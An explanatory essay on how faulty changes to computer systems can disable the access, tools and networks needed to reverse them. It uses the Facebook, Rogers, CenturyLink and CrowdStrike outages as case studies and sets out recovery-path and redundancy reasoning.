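# Faulty changes that disable the channels needed to reverse them

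## What does it mean for a change to block its own repair?

Operators of large computer systems routinely install software, edit settings, load data and run commands. When one of these changes goes wrong, they usually undo it. A faulty change blocks its own repair when it also disables something they need to undo it, such as the network connection to the machines, the login, the repair tools, the saved copy of the old settings, or the machines' ability to accept a fix. Even if the mistake is a single wrong line, the outage may last for hours because nobody can get to that line to correct it.

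This can happen with just one person and one server. Suppose an administrator manages a server in a distant data centre through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer over a network. She turns on the server's firewall, which decides which connections to let in. On Debian and Ubuntu Linux, a common firewall tool is ufw, and its manual, Debian's *ufw* (2023), gives a default policy of refusing every incoming connection that no rule allows. She has written no rule for port 22, which SSH uses. Her open session may drop at once or survive until she logs out or reboots the server, but her next login will fail. One short command would fix the problem, but she has to be logged in to the server to run it. An administrator in the Ubuntu forum thread *Enabled firewall now no SSH access* (2014) did this, rebooted, and reported having "no other way in as it's a remote server".

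The tool *iptables-apply* (Krafft and GW) loads new firewall rules and then asks the user to confirm them. If the rules have cut her connection, she cannot answer, and after ten seconds the tool restores the old rules. It does this on the machine itself, so the restore does not depend on the broken connection.

### The vocabulary

A *change* is any deliberate alteration to a running system, such as new software, a new setting, a data update or an operator's command. *Rollback* returns the system to the version or setting it had before a change, while *fixing forward* repairs the fault with a further change. Operators need to have different things ready for each. GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps its own source code on github.com, so an outage of the site would cut its engineers off from the code they need to fix it. The company therefore keeps a mirror of the code for fixing forward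 and already built software for rolling back.

Large services also divide into two parts, named after the parts of a router, a device that passes traffic between networks. A router's *data plane* moves packets, and its *control plane* creates and distributes the rules for moving them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies the same split to Amazon's cloud services. A rented server that is already running belongs to the data plane, and the machinery that launches a new one belongs to the control plane. Launching one requires finding a physical host with room, attaching a network interface and a disk, issuing credentials and more. Control planes therefore have more components, and AWS considers them statistically more likely to fail.

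A rollback is a change, so it normally goes through the control plane, which is more likely to be down than the data plane. AWS's *Static stability* describes how AWS builds its data planes to keep their existing state when the control plane fails. This protects users from many control-plane failures, but it also means that a data plane that has just received a bad setting will keep it if the control plane fails.

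### The links of a recovery path

A *recovery path* is everything needed to undo a change: an operator, proof of identity, a network route, a tool, a saved earlier state, and a target that can receive that state. If any of these is missing, the path is useless.

The person has to know what to reverse. The administrator in the 2014 thread got back into the server through a recovery mode but stopped there, not knowing what to edit.

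Staff usually prove their identity through a central login service, which can fail in the same outage they are trying to fix. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many of the world's websites, had two global outages in late 2025. In both, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Cloudflare guards its internal tools with the products it sells, and it wrote in 2026 that if a network-wide failure hits those products, "we lose the very pathways we need to fix them". The standard precaution is *break-glass access*, emergency permissions that let named staff act when the normal login or approval system is unavailable. Cloudflare had such permissions before the outages, but they covered few tools and only a handful of people held them.

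The firewall cut the network route, which Facebook also lost across its whole network in October 2021. Operators guard against this with *out-of-band access*, a way to reach machines that is meant not to use the network they serve, such as a console port on a separate line. On the mailing list of NANOG, the North American network operators' group, an engineer recalls a colleague who committed a bad router configuration and quit the session. Another colleague had to roll it back through the out-of-band console. A line that was separate when installed may since have come to share parts with the network.

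The tool is the program that applies the reversal, together with everything that program needs while it runs. GitHub describes a hypothetical case in which a database fault stops the site from serving downloads, and engineers must run a repair script on each affected database machine. The script fails if it tries to download a utility from GitHub. Even if the utility is already on the disk, the script may fail or hang if the utility checks GitHub for a newer version each time it runs. The script can also fail if it calls another internal service that attempts the download. Until recently, GitHub relied on each team to find such dependencies by reading its own scripts, and many were discovered only during an incident.

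The saved earlier state is often a *last known good configuration*, the settings that a system has recorded as working and restores in a rollback. The firewall tool can save these settings to a file whenever the administrator confirms new rules. If the system records faulty settings as working, a rollback restores the fault.

Finally, the target has to be running well enough to accept what the tool sends. In July 2024, a CrowdStrike security update crashed Windows computers, and many of them crashed again on every restart, so they could not reliably fetch the corrected file.

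Operators can therefore undo a change only if at least one recovery path needs nothing that the change has broken, directly or indirectly. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a path the change never touched may be down for some other reason. The firewall tool meets the condition because its path lies wholly inside the machine, where the new rules block nothing that it uses. The administrator's SSH session fails it because the session needs port 22, which the new rules block.

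It is easy to leave systems out of *P*. A login page needs a database, which needs a storage system, which needs a name server, the computer that translates names into network addresses. All of these belong in *P*. The hardest cases are *circular dependencies*, in which two systems each need the other in order to start or be repaired. *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale* describes a near miss at Meta, Facebook's parent company. The service that distributes programs to Meta's machines was overloaded, and downloads began to fail. The remedy was to start more copies of the service, but each new copy had to download its program before it could start. Meta had already found this loop and tested a way to break it. The trigger was load rather than a faulty change, but a bad release of the same service would have run into the same loop. Meta's engineers call their infrastructure "riddled with circular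 dependencies" and expect removing them all to be costly.

Operators can also limit *B*, the damage. In a *staged rollout*, they release a change to a small share of machines first and widen it only if those machines stay healthy. In 2025, Cloudflare already released new software this way, first to employee traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, beginning with those on free plans. Machines that the change has not yet reached still work, and so do any recovery paths that run through them. A *kill switch* (Google calls its own a red button) is a prepared control that turns off one feature without requiring engineers to build and ship a new version of the software, but the signal to switch off still has to reach the machine.

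### False redundancy

Operators who anticipate this usually keep a second path to the machine. Suppose each of two paths is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. But if both paths look up the machine's address on the same name server, a faulty change that breaks that server disables both. The 1% figure is accurate for ordinary days but can't be used to predict whether the paths will work on the day of the change.

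Not every faulty change will break the shared part. Let *p* be the chance that a path is down for reasons of its own, and *c* the chance that a faulty change breaks something both paths need. The chance that both paths are down is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*². With *p* and *c* both at 1%, this is about 1.01%, roughly a hundred times the 0.01% expected if the paths failed independently. Adding a third path that depends on the same shared part lowers it only to 1.0001%. Halving *c* lowers it to about 0.51%, so an operator with money for one improvement should usually spend it on removing the shared part. Weekly tests of both paths will not reveal this dependence, because the name server is working during the tests.

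The nuclear industry calls this a *common cause failure*, which a report from the IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. The US nuclear regulator's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* groups redundant parts according to whether they share a design, a maintenance routine or an environment. It describes a 1998 case at a reactor with two kinds of emergency feedwater pump, one driven by a motor and the other by a turbine. A fault in either drive would have left the other pump running, but both pumps failed through their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

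*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), which describes practice at Google, gives the example of data that one storage site can serve 99.9% of the time. With copies at three such sites, the data would be available 99.9999999% of the time if the sites failed independently. Failures are never quite independent, so the real figure is far lower, though still well above 99.9%. Distance is an imperfect guide to independence, and two different systems close together may serve better than the same system in two distant places. For example, if a company has identical login gateways on two continents and both take their settings from one central store, one bad setting can disable both.

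### Where the time goes

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines *time to restoration* (2015) as the interval from the instant of failure until restoration. For a faulty change, that interval has five parts, and losing a channel lengthens some of them far more than others.

| Part | What happens | Effect of a lost channel |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Alarms or customers report a fault | Longer if the alarms travel over the failed network |
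| Diagnosing | Engineers work out which change caused it | Longer if logs and dashboards are out of reach |
| Reaching | An engineer gets access to the machines | Lengthens most, from seconds to perhaps a journey |
| Applying | A tool restores the earlier state | Longer if staff must work by hand, machine by machine |
| Restarting | Machines and services come back up | Little change, unless one service needs another that is also down |

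Software teams tend not to count the time it takes to reach a faulty machine separately. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a guide for engineers who keep online services running, divides the time to mitigate into the time to detect a fault, the time to engage a responder and the time to fix it. Getting into the machine counts as part of the fix, which is reasonable as long as a login takes seconds. People who repair physical equipment cannot assume such quick access, and Electropedia's definition of *corrective maintenance time* explicitly includes logistic delays, which include travel to the site.

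Treynor and colleagues show how little time a strict availability target leaves for repair. A service that promises 99.99% availability may be down for 53 minutes a year. They set aside 26 of those minutes for failures in five other services it depends on, which leaves 27 for its own faults. They expect one full outage a year and three that each hit a fifth of the service, equivalent to 1.6 full outages, so each may last about 17 minutes. They allow two minutes for detection and five for an engineer to start work on the alert. That leaves ten minutes to diagnose the fault, reach the machines, apply a fix and restart. If an engineer had to drive for an hour to reach the machines, a single full outage would exceed the year's 53 minutes before the engineer arrived.

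People often defend changing a system quickly by saying that they can reverse the change. Treynor and colleagues let development teams launch freely while their service stays within its allowance of downtime, and they list easy, fast and reliable rollback as one way to stay within it. Cloudflare could send a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds, and called that speed "a feature" because it let the company react quickly. Relying on rollback to make fast change safe assumes that a correction can spread as fast as the mistake did. In both of Cloudflare's outages, the faulty configuration took down the network in seconds. The first outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes and the second about 25 minutes, and Cloudflare attributes part of the delay in both to staff being unable to get into their own tools.

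## Why could engineers at Facebook and Rogers not undo their changes remotely?

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command at Facebook disconnected all of the company's data centres from one another. Its engineers lost their tools and the connections they would have used to send a correction. Nine months later Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, cut itself off through a different mistake and took about 26 hours to restore its services.

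### How Facebook disconnected its data centres

Facebook connects its sites with a private network called the backbone, made up of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable and the routers that direct its traffic. Some sites are large data centres that store data and do the heavy computing. Smaller sites receive requests from nearby phones, pass them over the backbone to a large data centre and send back the answers.

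Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router's software. According to Facebook's account, published the day after the outage, someone doing this kind of work issued a command meant to assess how much backbone capacity was available worldwide. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook's audit tool is supposed to stop dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through.

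A second failure followed within moments. The domain name system (DNS) is the worldwide set of servers that turn names such as facebook.com into addresses. Facebook's small sites hold the DNS servers for its names. The rest of the internet can reach those servers because their addresses are announced through the border gateway protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If a DNS server can't contact the data centres, it withdraws its BGP announcement, because the lost contact suggests that something is wrong with its connection.

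This rule makes sense when one site has a bad connection, since users can go to another site. On 4 October all the sites lost contact at the same time, so they all withdrew. The DNS servers were still running, but no one on the internet could find them.

Users would have been cut off even without the withdrawal, because the data centres behind the DNS servers were unreachable. The withdrawal probably did more harm to the repair than to users. Facebook's engineers had no normal access to the data centres, because that access ran over the networks that had gone down, and their out-of-band access was down too. Many of the internal tools they would normally use to investigate an outage had also stopped working because they needed DNS.

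The failure of the out-of-band network matters most, but Facebook acknowledged it in half a sentence and gave no reason. The network may have shared some fibre with the backbone, or its equipment may have relied on the same name servers. Either would be false redundancy, but both are guesses. When a reporter for *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, asked about the audit tool, a company spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add to its post.

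### Getting in by hand

With no remote way in, Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to find the fault and restart the systems there. This was slow because the buildings are designed to be hard to enter, and the routers and other hardware inside are hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm what had happened and restore the backbone only after Facebook activated special secure-access procedures that let people get in and work on the machines. The company has not published how long each step took. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. US Eastern time, according to the network-monitoring firm Kentik, and ended that evening.

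Press reports also said that employees' building badges stopped working during the Facebook outage and locked them out. Communications of the ACM, summarising the news coverage, wrote that engineers could not physically get into the data centres. Facebook's post does not mention badges and describes entry as slow rather than impossible. The badge story is plausible, because a door reader that checks each badge against a central server would fail along with the network. If it is true, the outage also blocked physical entry, the only remaining way in. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the loss of the network, the out-of-band access and the tools, all of which Facebook confirmed.

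After restoring the backbone, Facebook's engineers brought services back in steps and managed the load as it rose. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that switching everything on at once would put their electrical systems at risk. A sudden surge of traffic could also have crashed services again or overwhelmed the caches, the fast stores of recently used data that keep most requests away from the databases.

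Facebook runs "storm drills", in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how the rest performs. It credits those drills for a restart without further large failures, but it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. When a drill takes one region offline, engineers can still work from the others. The drills had therefore prepared them to bring services back online, but not to do so without access to the systems.

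Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president for infrastructure, wrote the post and defended the strict security that had slowed his engineers down. He thought much stronger protection every day was worth a slower recovery from an event he hoped would be rare. This is a reasonable defence of guarded buildings and locked-down routers, because they provide protection all year and very few outages require someone to touch the hardware. It does not justify the loss of out-of-band access, though. If that access had worked, the engineers would not have needed to enter the buildings, and Janardhan gave no security reason for its failure.

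Outside experts criticized an earlier step, the command itself. Fred Cohen, who runs a security consultancy, told the magazine that no single act should have consequences on this scale, and he called Facebook negligent. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, said an intruder could have brought down the whole network with the same command. Both men were judging from the blog post and could not know what other checks the company had. Even if Facebook was not negligent, Cohen's reasoning holds, because all tools have bugs. A lone check will eventually let a bad command through, and the damage will then depend on how much of the network one command can affect.

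### Rogers and the filter it deleted

Rogers carried its mobile, home internet, telephone and business traffic over one central network, its IP core, which it was upgrading in seven phases. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during the sixth phase, staff deleted a filter from the settings of a distribution router, one of the machines that sit between customers' connections and the core. The filter had limited how many internet routes the distribution routers passed to the core. Without it, the distribution routers sent the core routers far more routing information than they could hold. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept and began failing within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

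Most of the public detail about the Rogers outage comes from *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned from the consultancy Xona Partners. Xona relied mainly on Rogers' answers to its questions, and many passages in the published version are redacted.

Rogers' technology chief, McKenzie (2022), swore in *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* that the core was fully redundant, with equipment in different places and several paths across the country. This did not help, because the distribution routers flooded all the core routers, and the spares crashed with the rest. McKenzie added that the same would have happened to any carrier whose mobile and fixed services share one core. He was giving evidence in a case about Rogers' takeover of a rival, Shaw, so he had a reason to present the design as normal. But the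 consultants also found the design common among large carriers and did not consider it a flaw.

As at Facebook, a check that should have caught the change failed. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk when it began, but its formula lowered the rating as each phase succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating was low. A low rating meant that nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or seek approval from higher up. But the success of five earlier phases is little evidence that a sixth will be safe if it does something different. Xona Partners judged that any change to this kind of filter should count as high risk, regardless of earlier successes.

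### A repair network that ran over the broken one

Rogers' engineers monitored and repaired its equipment through a management network that relied on the IP core. When the core crashed, employees working remotely could not get into the management network, so they could not reach the crashed routers. The network operations centre (the control room for the whole system) and several other critical sites had no backup line from another carrier. Engineers also lost the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely, and IT World Canada reported that this slowed both the search for the fault and the restoration. Rogers did not restore the corporate VPN on its fixed network until 19 hours after the deletion.

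Staff therefore had to travel, and they reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began. This delay alone was more than twice the yearly downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows, and the repair had barely started. Rogers also had to send technicians to remote sites to work on the affected routers. Xona Partners could not establish when they arrived.

Rogers staff also had trouble reaching one another. Most relied on Rogers for their phones and home internet, and only a limited number had SIM cards from another carrier. An incident manager opened a conference call 47 minutes after the deletion, but many of the people needed had no working phone or internet connection. Nearly five hours in, Rogers was sending rival carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites so that staff there could speak to the emergency team. Rogers later said it took almost four hours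 to warn the operators of the 9-1-1 network because its operations centre had no connection.

Rogers had held emergency drills before 2022, but according to Xona Partners, they revealed neither the shortage of phones nor the missing backup line. A tabletop drill, in which people talk through an imagined outage, can easily miss such gaps because the participants are in the same room and can already talk to each other. Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought backup lines from other carriers for its operations centre and critical sites, and given everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other carriers.

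### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Xona Partners found that Rogers took about 14 hours to pinpoint the cause, which was more than half of the outage. At first, the engineers did not have the error logs from the failed routers. Early that morning, the company's technology chief at the time warned his counterparts at two rival carriers, Bell and TELUS, of possible cyberattacks, so Rogers had evidently not yet ruled out an attack.

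Rogers had also made several changes in the same overnight maintenance window. Its incident team identified two of them as possible causes and at first focused on rolling back one. The published review does not disclose which one, but it attributes part of the early misdiagnosis to the number of changes made in that window. Technicians first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them. Specialists from the router manufacturers could have helped, but they were not actively involved early on.

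It is unclear how much of the 14 hours was due to lost access and how much to having several recent changes that could have been the cause. Many entries in the review's public timeline are blacked out, so it does not show when the engineers regained management access. The two problems probably made each other worse. The engineers might have spotted the flood of routes quickly if they had had the logs, and they could have reversed the change without the logs if it had been the only recent one.

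Xona Partners also looked at automatic rollback, which works on a router much as *iptables-apply* does on a firewall. Rogers had not set it up on either kind of router. The consultants were unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. One difficulty is that the core took up to two minutes to start failing, and by then an engineer who had seen nothing wrong might already have confirmed the change. Restoring the filter would have stopped the flood, but it would not have restarted core routers that had already crashed.

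Rogers described the repair in a letter to the regulator, which McKenzie attached to his statement. Its team first gathered in and around the operations centre and re-established access to the network. The engineers then traced the fault to three distribution routers, disconnected them, and restarted the core and surrounding equipment in a controlled sequence.

Like Facebook, Rogers limited the load on its network as it restarted. Engineers capped how many phones could register at a time, because millions registering at once could have overwhelmed the network again. They had learned to do this from a Rogers outage in April 2021. They restored mobile service first, largely so that customers could call 9-1-1. Rogers wrote in its letter that service began returning in the afternoon, but the earliest restoration in the review's timeline was at 20:32, almost 16 hours after the deletion.

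### CenturyLink's rule against its own messenger

During an outage at the American carrier CenturyLink on 30 August 2020, the faulty change blocked the protocol needed to withdraw it. A customer had asked CenturyLink to block traffic from one internet address. CenturyLink sent out the rule using Flowspec, an extension of BGP that spreads firewall rules across a network almost instantly. According to Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, which cites the company's explanation to its customers, someone wrote the rule with wildcards instead of the single address. CenturyLink's statement, reproduced in Qrator.Radar's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020), confirms that the rule prevented BGP sessions from establishing across the company's network. Prince's *August 30th 2020* (2020) explains that Flowspec rules travel over BGP, so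 a router that obeyed the rule could no longer receive the message cancelling it.

The rest is less certain. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, suggested that the routers were stuck in a loop, and Medina and Kesavan came to the same view. A router that dropped BGP would also drop the rule it had learned through BGP. It would then reconnect, work through the list of updates until it reached the rule, and disconnect again. This would explain why the volume of BGP messages stayed high throughout the outage, when a simple block should have produced one burst and then quiet. Prince also suggested that the overloaded routers made it hard for engineers to log in, but he labelled this as speculation.

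CenturyLink ended the outage with a global configuration change that blocked the rule, but its statement didn't explain how engineers got that change to the routers. Cloudflare's errors stopped after about four and a half hours, while Medina and Kesavan put the outage at nearly five hours.

Customers also could not move all their traffic off CenturyLink's failed network, because its routers kept advertising routes to their networks after they had told the company to stop. Bush (2020), in *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, a post to a mailing list about outages, complained that the company's formal explanation "completely ignores the stuck routes", which he thought did more damage. Lewis (2020), writing under the same subject line on the NANOG list, wondered whether the company's own people fully understood what had happened.

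### Which link broke in each case

| Link in the recovery path | Facebook, 2021 | Rogers, 2022 | CenturyLink, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Could confirm the cause only on site | Could not easily reach each other, and took about 14 hours to find the cause | Not known |
| Login | Press reports of dead badges, which the company's post does not mention | No reported failure | Trouble logging in, but only as speculation |
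| Network route | Normal and out-of-band access both down | Management network relied on the failed core, with no line from another carrier | BGP sessions could not establish |
| Tools | Many needed DNS | No automatic rollback | Flowspec depended on BGP |
| Saved earlier state | No reported loss | No reported loss | No reported loss |
| Target | Routers hard to modify, even on site | Core routers had crashed and needed restarting | Routers probably caught in a loop |

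All three companies lost the network route they needed to restore their earlier settings, but none reported losing the settings themselves. Rogers also did not know which settings to restore. A working out-of-band line would have spared Facebook's engineers the journeys and the slow entry to its buildings. Rogers would have gained less, because its engineers would have had the logs sooner but would still have faced two suspect changes and a set of crashed routers.

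The weakness at Rogers was also easier to find in advance. Anyone who traced the management network's connections would have seen that they led into the core, and Rogers could have fixed this cheaply with a line from another carrier. Facebook already had a second route, but it failed when it was needed. The company has not explained why, so other operators who rely on out-of-band access can't tell from this outage whether theirs has the same flaw.

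## Why did withdrawing the CrowdStrike update not repair the crashed computers?

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Unlike Facebook and Rogers, which had lost the networks they needed to correct their mistakes, CrowdStrike could still send a corrected file. However, the computers that most needed it crashed before they could download it, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

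Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many CrowdStrike customers are large organisations that run critical services, such as airlines and banks.

### Why part of the sensor runs in the kernel

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a *sensor* on customers' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware for all other programs. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why many security companies put code there. From the kernel, a security program can see every program that starts and every file that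 changes. It can load early enough during start-up to catch malware that tries to load first. It is also harder for intruders to switch off, even with administrator rights.

But a failure in the kernel is much more serious. If a word processor fails, Windows closes it and the user can reopen it. Kernel code can't be restarted this way, so after a serious error there, Windows stops the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

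CrowdStrike updates its sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sends out *channel files*, which hold patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), this happens several times a day, so that customers get protection against new attack methods without waiting for new software. In July 2024, channel files were not released in stages. A customer that had chosen to stay on an older version of the sensor still received the faulty file if that version was 7.11, released in February, or later.

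Each new version of the sensor also has to pass Microsoft's certification tests, which CrowdStrike runs with the channel files current at the time. Channel files written later go through CrowdStrike's own checks before release. As CrowdStrike stresses, a channel file is configuration data and not kernel code, but code in the kernel reads the file, and its contents affect which part of memory that code tries to read. A certified program can therefore crash because of data that did not exist when it passed its tests.

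### How Channel File 291 crashed Windows

The faulty file, Channel File 291, dealt with named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another and attackers sometimes abuse. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor gathered 20 pieces of information about the event and compared them with the patterns in the file. But CrowdStrike had defined these patterns with 21 fields.

Nobody at CrowdStrike noticed the mismatch for months. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes this partly to the earlier patterns, which all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The patterns passed a stress test in March 2024 and worked on customers' computers in four releases that March and April.

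On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks channel files before release used the definition with 21 fields, so it approved the file. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20 and read whatever was in memory just past the end of the list, an error called an *out-of-bounds read*. The sensor treated this stray data as the address of the value it wanted. Its code checked that the address was not empty, but the stray data was meaningless rather than empty, so it passed the check. When the sensor tried to read from that address, Windows crashed.

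CrowdStrike said it sent out the new patterns without further testing partly because earlier releases had succeeded. As at Rogers, the earlier changes had never used the part that failed.

### Why the correction could not reach a crashed computer

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the update's release at 04:09 UTC and its reversal at 05:27. Computers that were off or disconnected throughout those 78 minutes never received the faulty file. Computers that received it but were still running received the corrected version automatically.

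The crashed computers still had the faulty file saved on their disks. When one restarted, the sensor loaded the file again, and Windows crashed at the next named-pipe event that the sensor checked. Ordinary programs use named pipes all the time, so the next crash usually came soon.

The corrected file normally reached a computer only through the sensor. Windows had to start and connect to the network, and the sensor then had to contact CrowdStrike's servers and save the new file, all before the next crash. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told customers that day that the company had "quickly identified the issue and deployed a fix". The fix was available on CrowdStrike's servers, but a crashed computer had to stay running long enough to download it.

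Some computers downloaded the correction before crashing again. 404 Media reported that Microsoft advised users to keep restarting, in some cases up to 15 times, and Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* suggested as many as 15 to 20 attempts. Stanford added that a computer that stayed online for more than 15 minutes had probably downloaded the correction. CrowdStrike strongly recommended plugging in a network cable first, because wired computers get online considerably faster than those on Wi-Fi.

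If each restart had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 15 restarts would repair about 79% of computers and 20 would repair about 88%. But the attempts were probably not independent. A laptop with slow Wi-Fi would crash each time before it could download the corrected file, while a wired desktop might download it on the second try. This would explain why repeated restarts worked well for some people and not at all for others.

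On 23 July, CrowdStrike added the faulty file version to a list of known-bad files on its servers. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), this could automatically repair some crashing computers if they had strong network connections. A sensor could presumably receive the listing faster than it could download a new file, but the computer still had to get online before it crashed.

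The sensor evidently could not go back to an earlier file on its own either, since computers kept crashing on the same one. If it had counted failed starts and skipped its newest file after the third, it would not have needed a network to recover, as *iptables-apply* restores old firewall rules without one.

### Deleting the file by hand

CrowdStrike published its first alert at 05:30 UTC, three minutes after withdrawing the file, and added instructions for repairing individual computers an hour later. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advises restarting first and, if the computer crashes again, deleting the file. There were two ways to start the computer without running the sensor. Safe Mode starts Windows with a minimal set of drivers, while the Windows Recovery Environment is a small, separate repair system on the same computer. With the recovery environment,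 the repair went roughly as follows:

1. Let the computer crash several times in a row. University of Illinois' *HOWTO* advised users to turn the computer on and walk away, since the recovery screen appears after the third attempt.
2. Open the troubleshooting menu and choose the command prompt.
3. Type in the disk's recovery key if the disk is encrypted.
4. Go to the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows drivers and delete the file whose name begins with "C-00000291".
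5. Restart the computer normally.

The repair takes an experienced technician a few minutes, but someone has to be at the keyboard. CrowdStrike made a video showing employees working from home how to repair their own laptops, and told them to follow it only if their IT department asked them to. This caution was reasonable, since within days CrowdStrike was warning of criminals who were using a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update to spread software that steals data.

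Microsoft released a tool on 20 July that put the repair on a USB stick. According to SecurityWeek, an administrator needed a working 64-bit Windows computer to create the stick, so a company whose Windows computers had all crashed would have had to borrow one. The stick saved typing, but someone still had to carry it to each computer. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock to help customers (Microsoft, 2024).

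### The encryption key

Many business computers use BitLocker, the Windows feature that encrypts the whole disk. Normally, a security chip in the computer, the TPM, helps unlock the disk during start-up. If someone changes important start-up settings or tries to open the disk from a repair system, BitLocker requires a 48-digit recovery key. This prevents a thief from reading the disk of a stolen laptop, but it also locks out an administrator who has the laptop in hand and cannot find the key.

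Large organisations often keep BitLocker recovery keys in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers. CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory 2.0* (2024) lists it first among the places to look for a missing key. Active Directory runs on Windows servers, and if a company used Falcon on those servers, they could crash too, along with the keys stored on them. If BitLocker also protected the servers, administrators would need a recovery key before they could repair them.

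TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* confirms that the outage kept some organisations from readily accessing their keys, though it does not say how many or where they had stored them. Hung Nguyen, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024), said that many administrators could not access the keys and that in some cases the only option was to wipe the disk and reinstall Windows. This removed the fault but also erased any data without a backup. A company could cheaply avoid the circular dependency by keeping the keys for its own directory servers on paper in a safe.

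Once the keys were found, someone still had to enter 48 digits on each machine. The outage crashed hundreds of PCs and more than 100 servers at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia. According to TechSpot, the firm's staff considered reading keys to employees over the phone but rejected the idea as too risky. Rob Woltz, a senior systems engineer there, remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard even before Windows has started. The firm could still access its keys, so his team wrote a script that displayed each one as a barcode on the screen of a secure management server, and bought scanners for about 55 Australian dollars each. Each PC then took three to five minutes to repair, while each server, repaired manually, took about 20.

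Administrators without recovery keys got some help on 20 July. Nguyen's team had discovered that BitLocker does not check every start-up setting for changes. They could start a computer from a USB stick and rewrite only the unchecked settings to put it into Safe Mode without the recovery key. In Safe Mode, the computer picked up CrowdStrike's correction automatically. The same day, CrowdStrike published a similar procedure, which it called experimental. Microsoft later updated its USB tool, and Windows Central's *Updated CrowdStrike recovery tool can save you from Blue Screen of Death* reports that one of the tool's two options needed no BitLocker key.

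Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested CrowdStrike's procedure, told TechTarget that these methods were not a hole in the encryption, because the disk remained protected and anyone starting Safe Mode still had to log in with a valid account. The login requirement also limited their use, since the person at the keyboard needed a password that worked on that computer, as well as a PIN if the company had set BitLocker to require one at start-up.

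Disk encryption is worth having, and the main fault here was how companies stored the keys. But Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, also criticised Microsoft because its tools gave customers little help in recovering encrypted computers. The firm expected the problem to grow, because a forthcoming version of Windows 11 would turn on encryption by default on new installations and on more types of computer. Some organisations might then not learn that their disks were encrypted until they needed the keys.

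### Repairing servers without touching them

Servers in a public cloud such as Amazon's or Microsoft's are *virtual machines*, which share physical computers with other customers' machines. Customers can't plug a keyboard into them, but they can move a disk from one to another more easily than the owner of a crashed laptop can. CrowdStrike told customers to detach the disk from the crashed virtual machine, back it up, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the file and then move the disk back. Customers could instead restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09 UTC, which was quicker but lost anything written since.

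Both routes worked because the cloud provider's control plane did not depend on the crashed machine. The provider's own systems moved the disk on the customer's instructions, even though Windows would not start. Some virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, also recovered after several restarts. For others, Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike to change the start-up settings so that the machines could run long enough to download the corrected file. Customers could request this change through Azure's website.

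Some companies had similar access to their own physical servers. Microsoft published steps for servers with a *virtual console*, which gives an administrator the server's screen and power button over the network, even when the operating system is not running. The administrator could load a repair disc image through the console, restart the server from it and delete the file. This kind of out-of-band access failed at Facebook, but it worked here because the faulty file had damaged Windows, not the network. Few desktop PCs and laptops have an equivalent, so most of the travelling was to reach them.

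### How long recovery took

By CrowdStrike's count, the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the faulty release. It reached about 99% by the evening of 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery.

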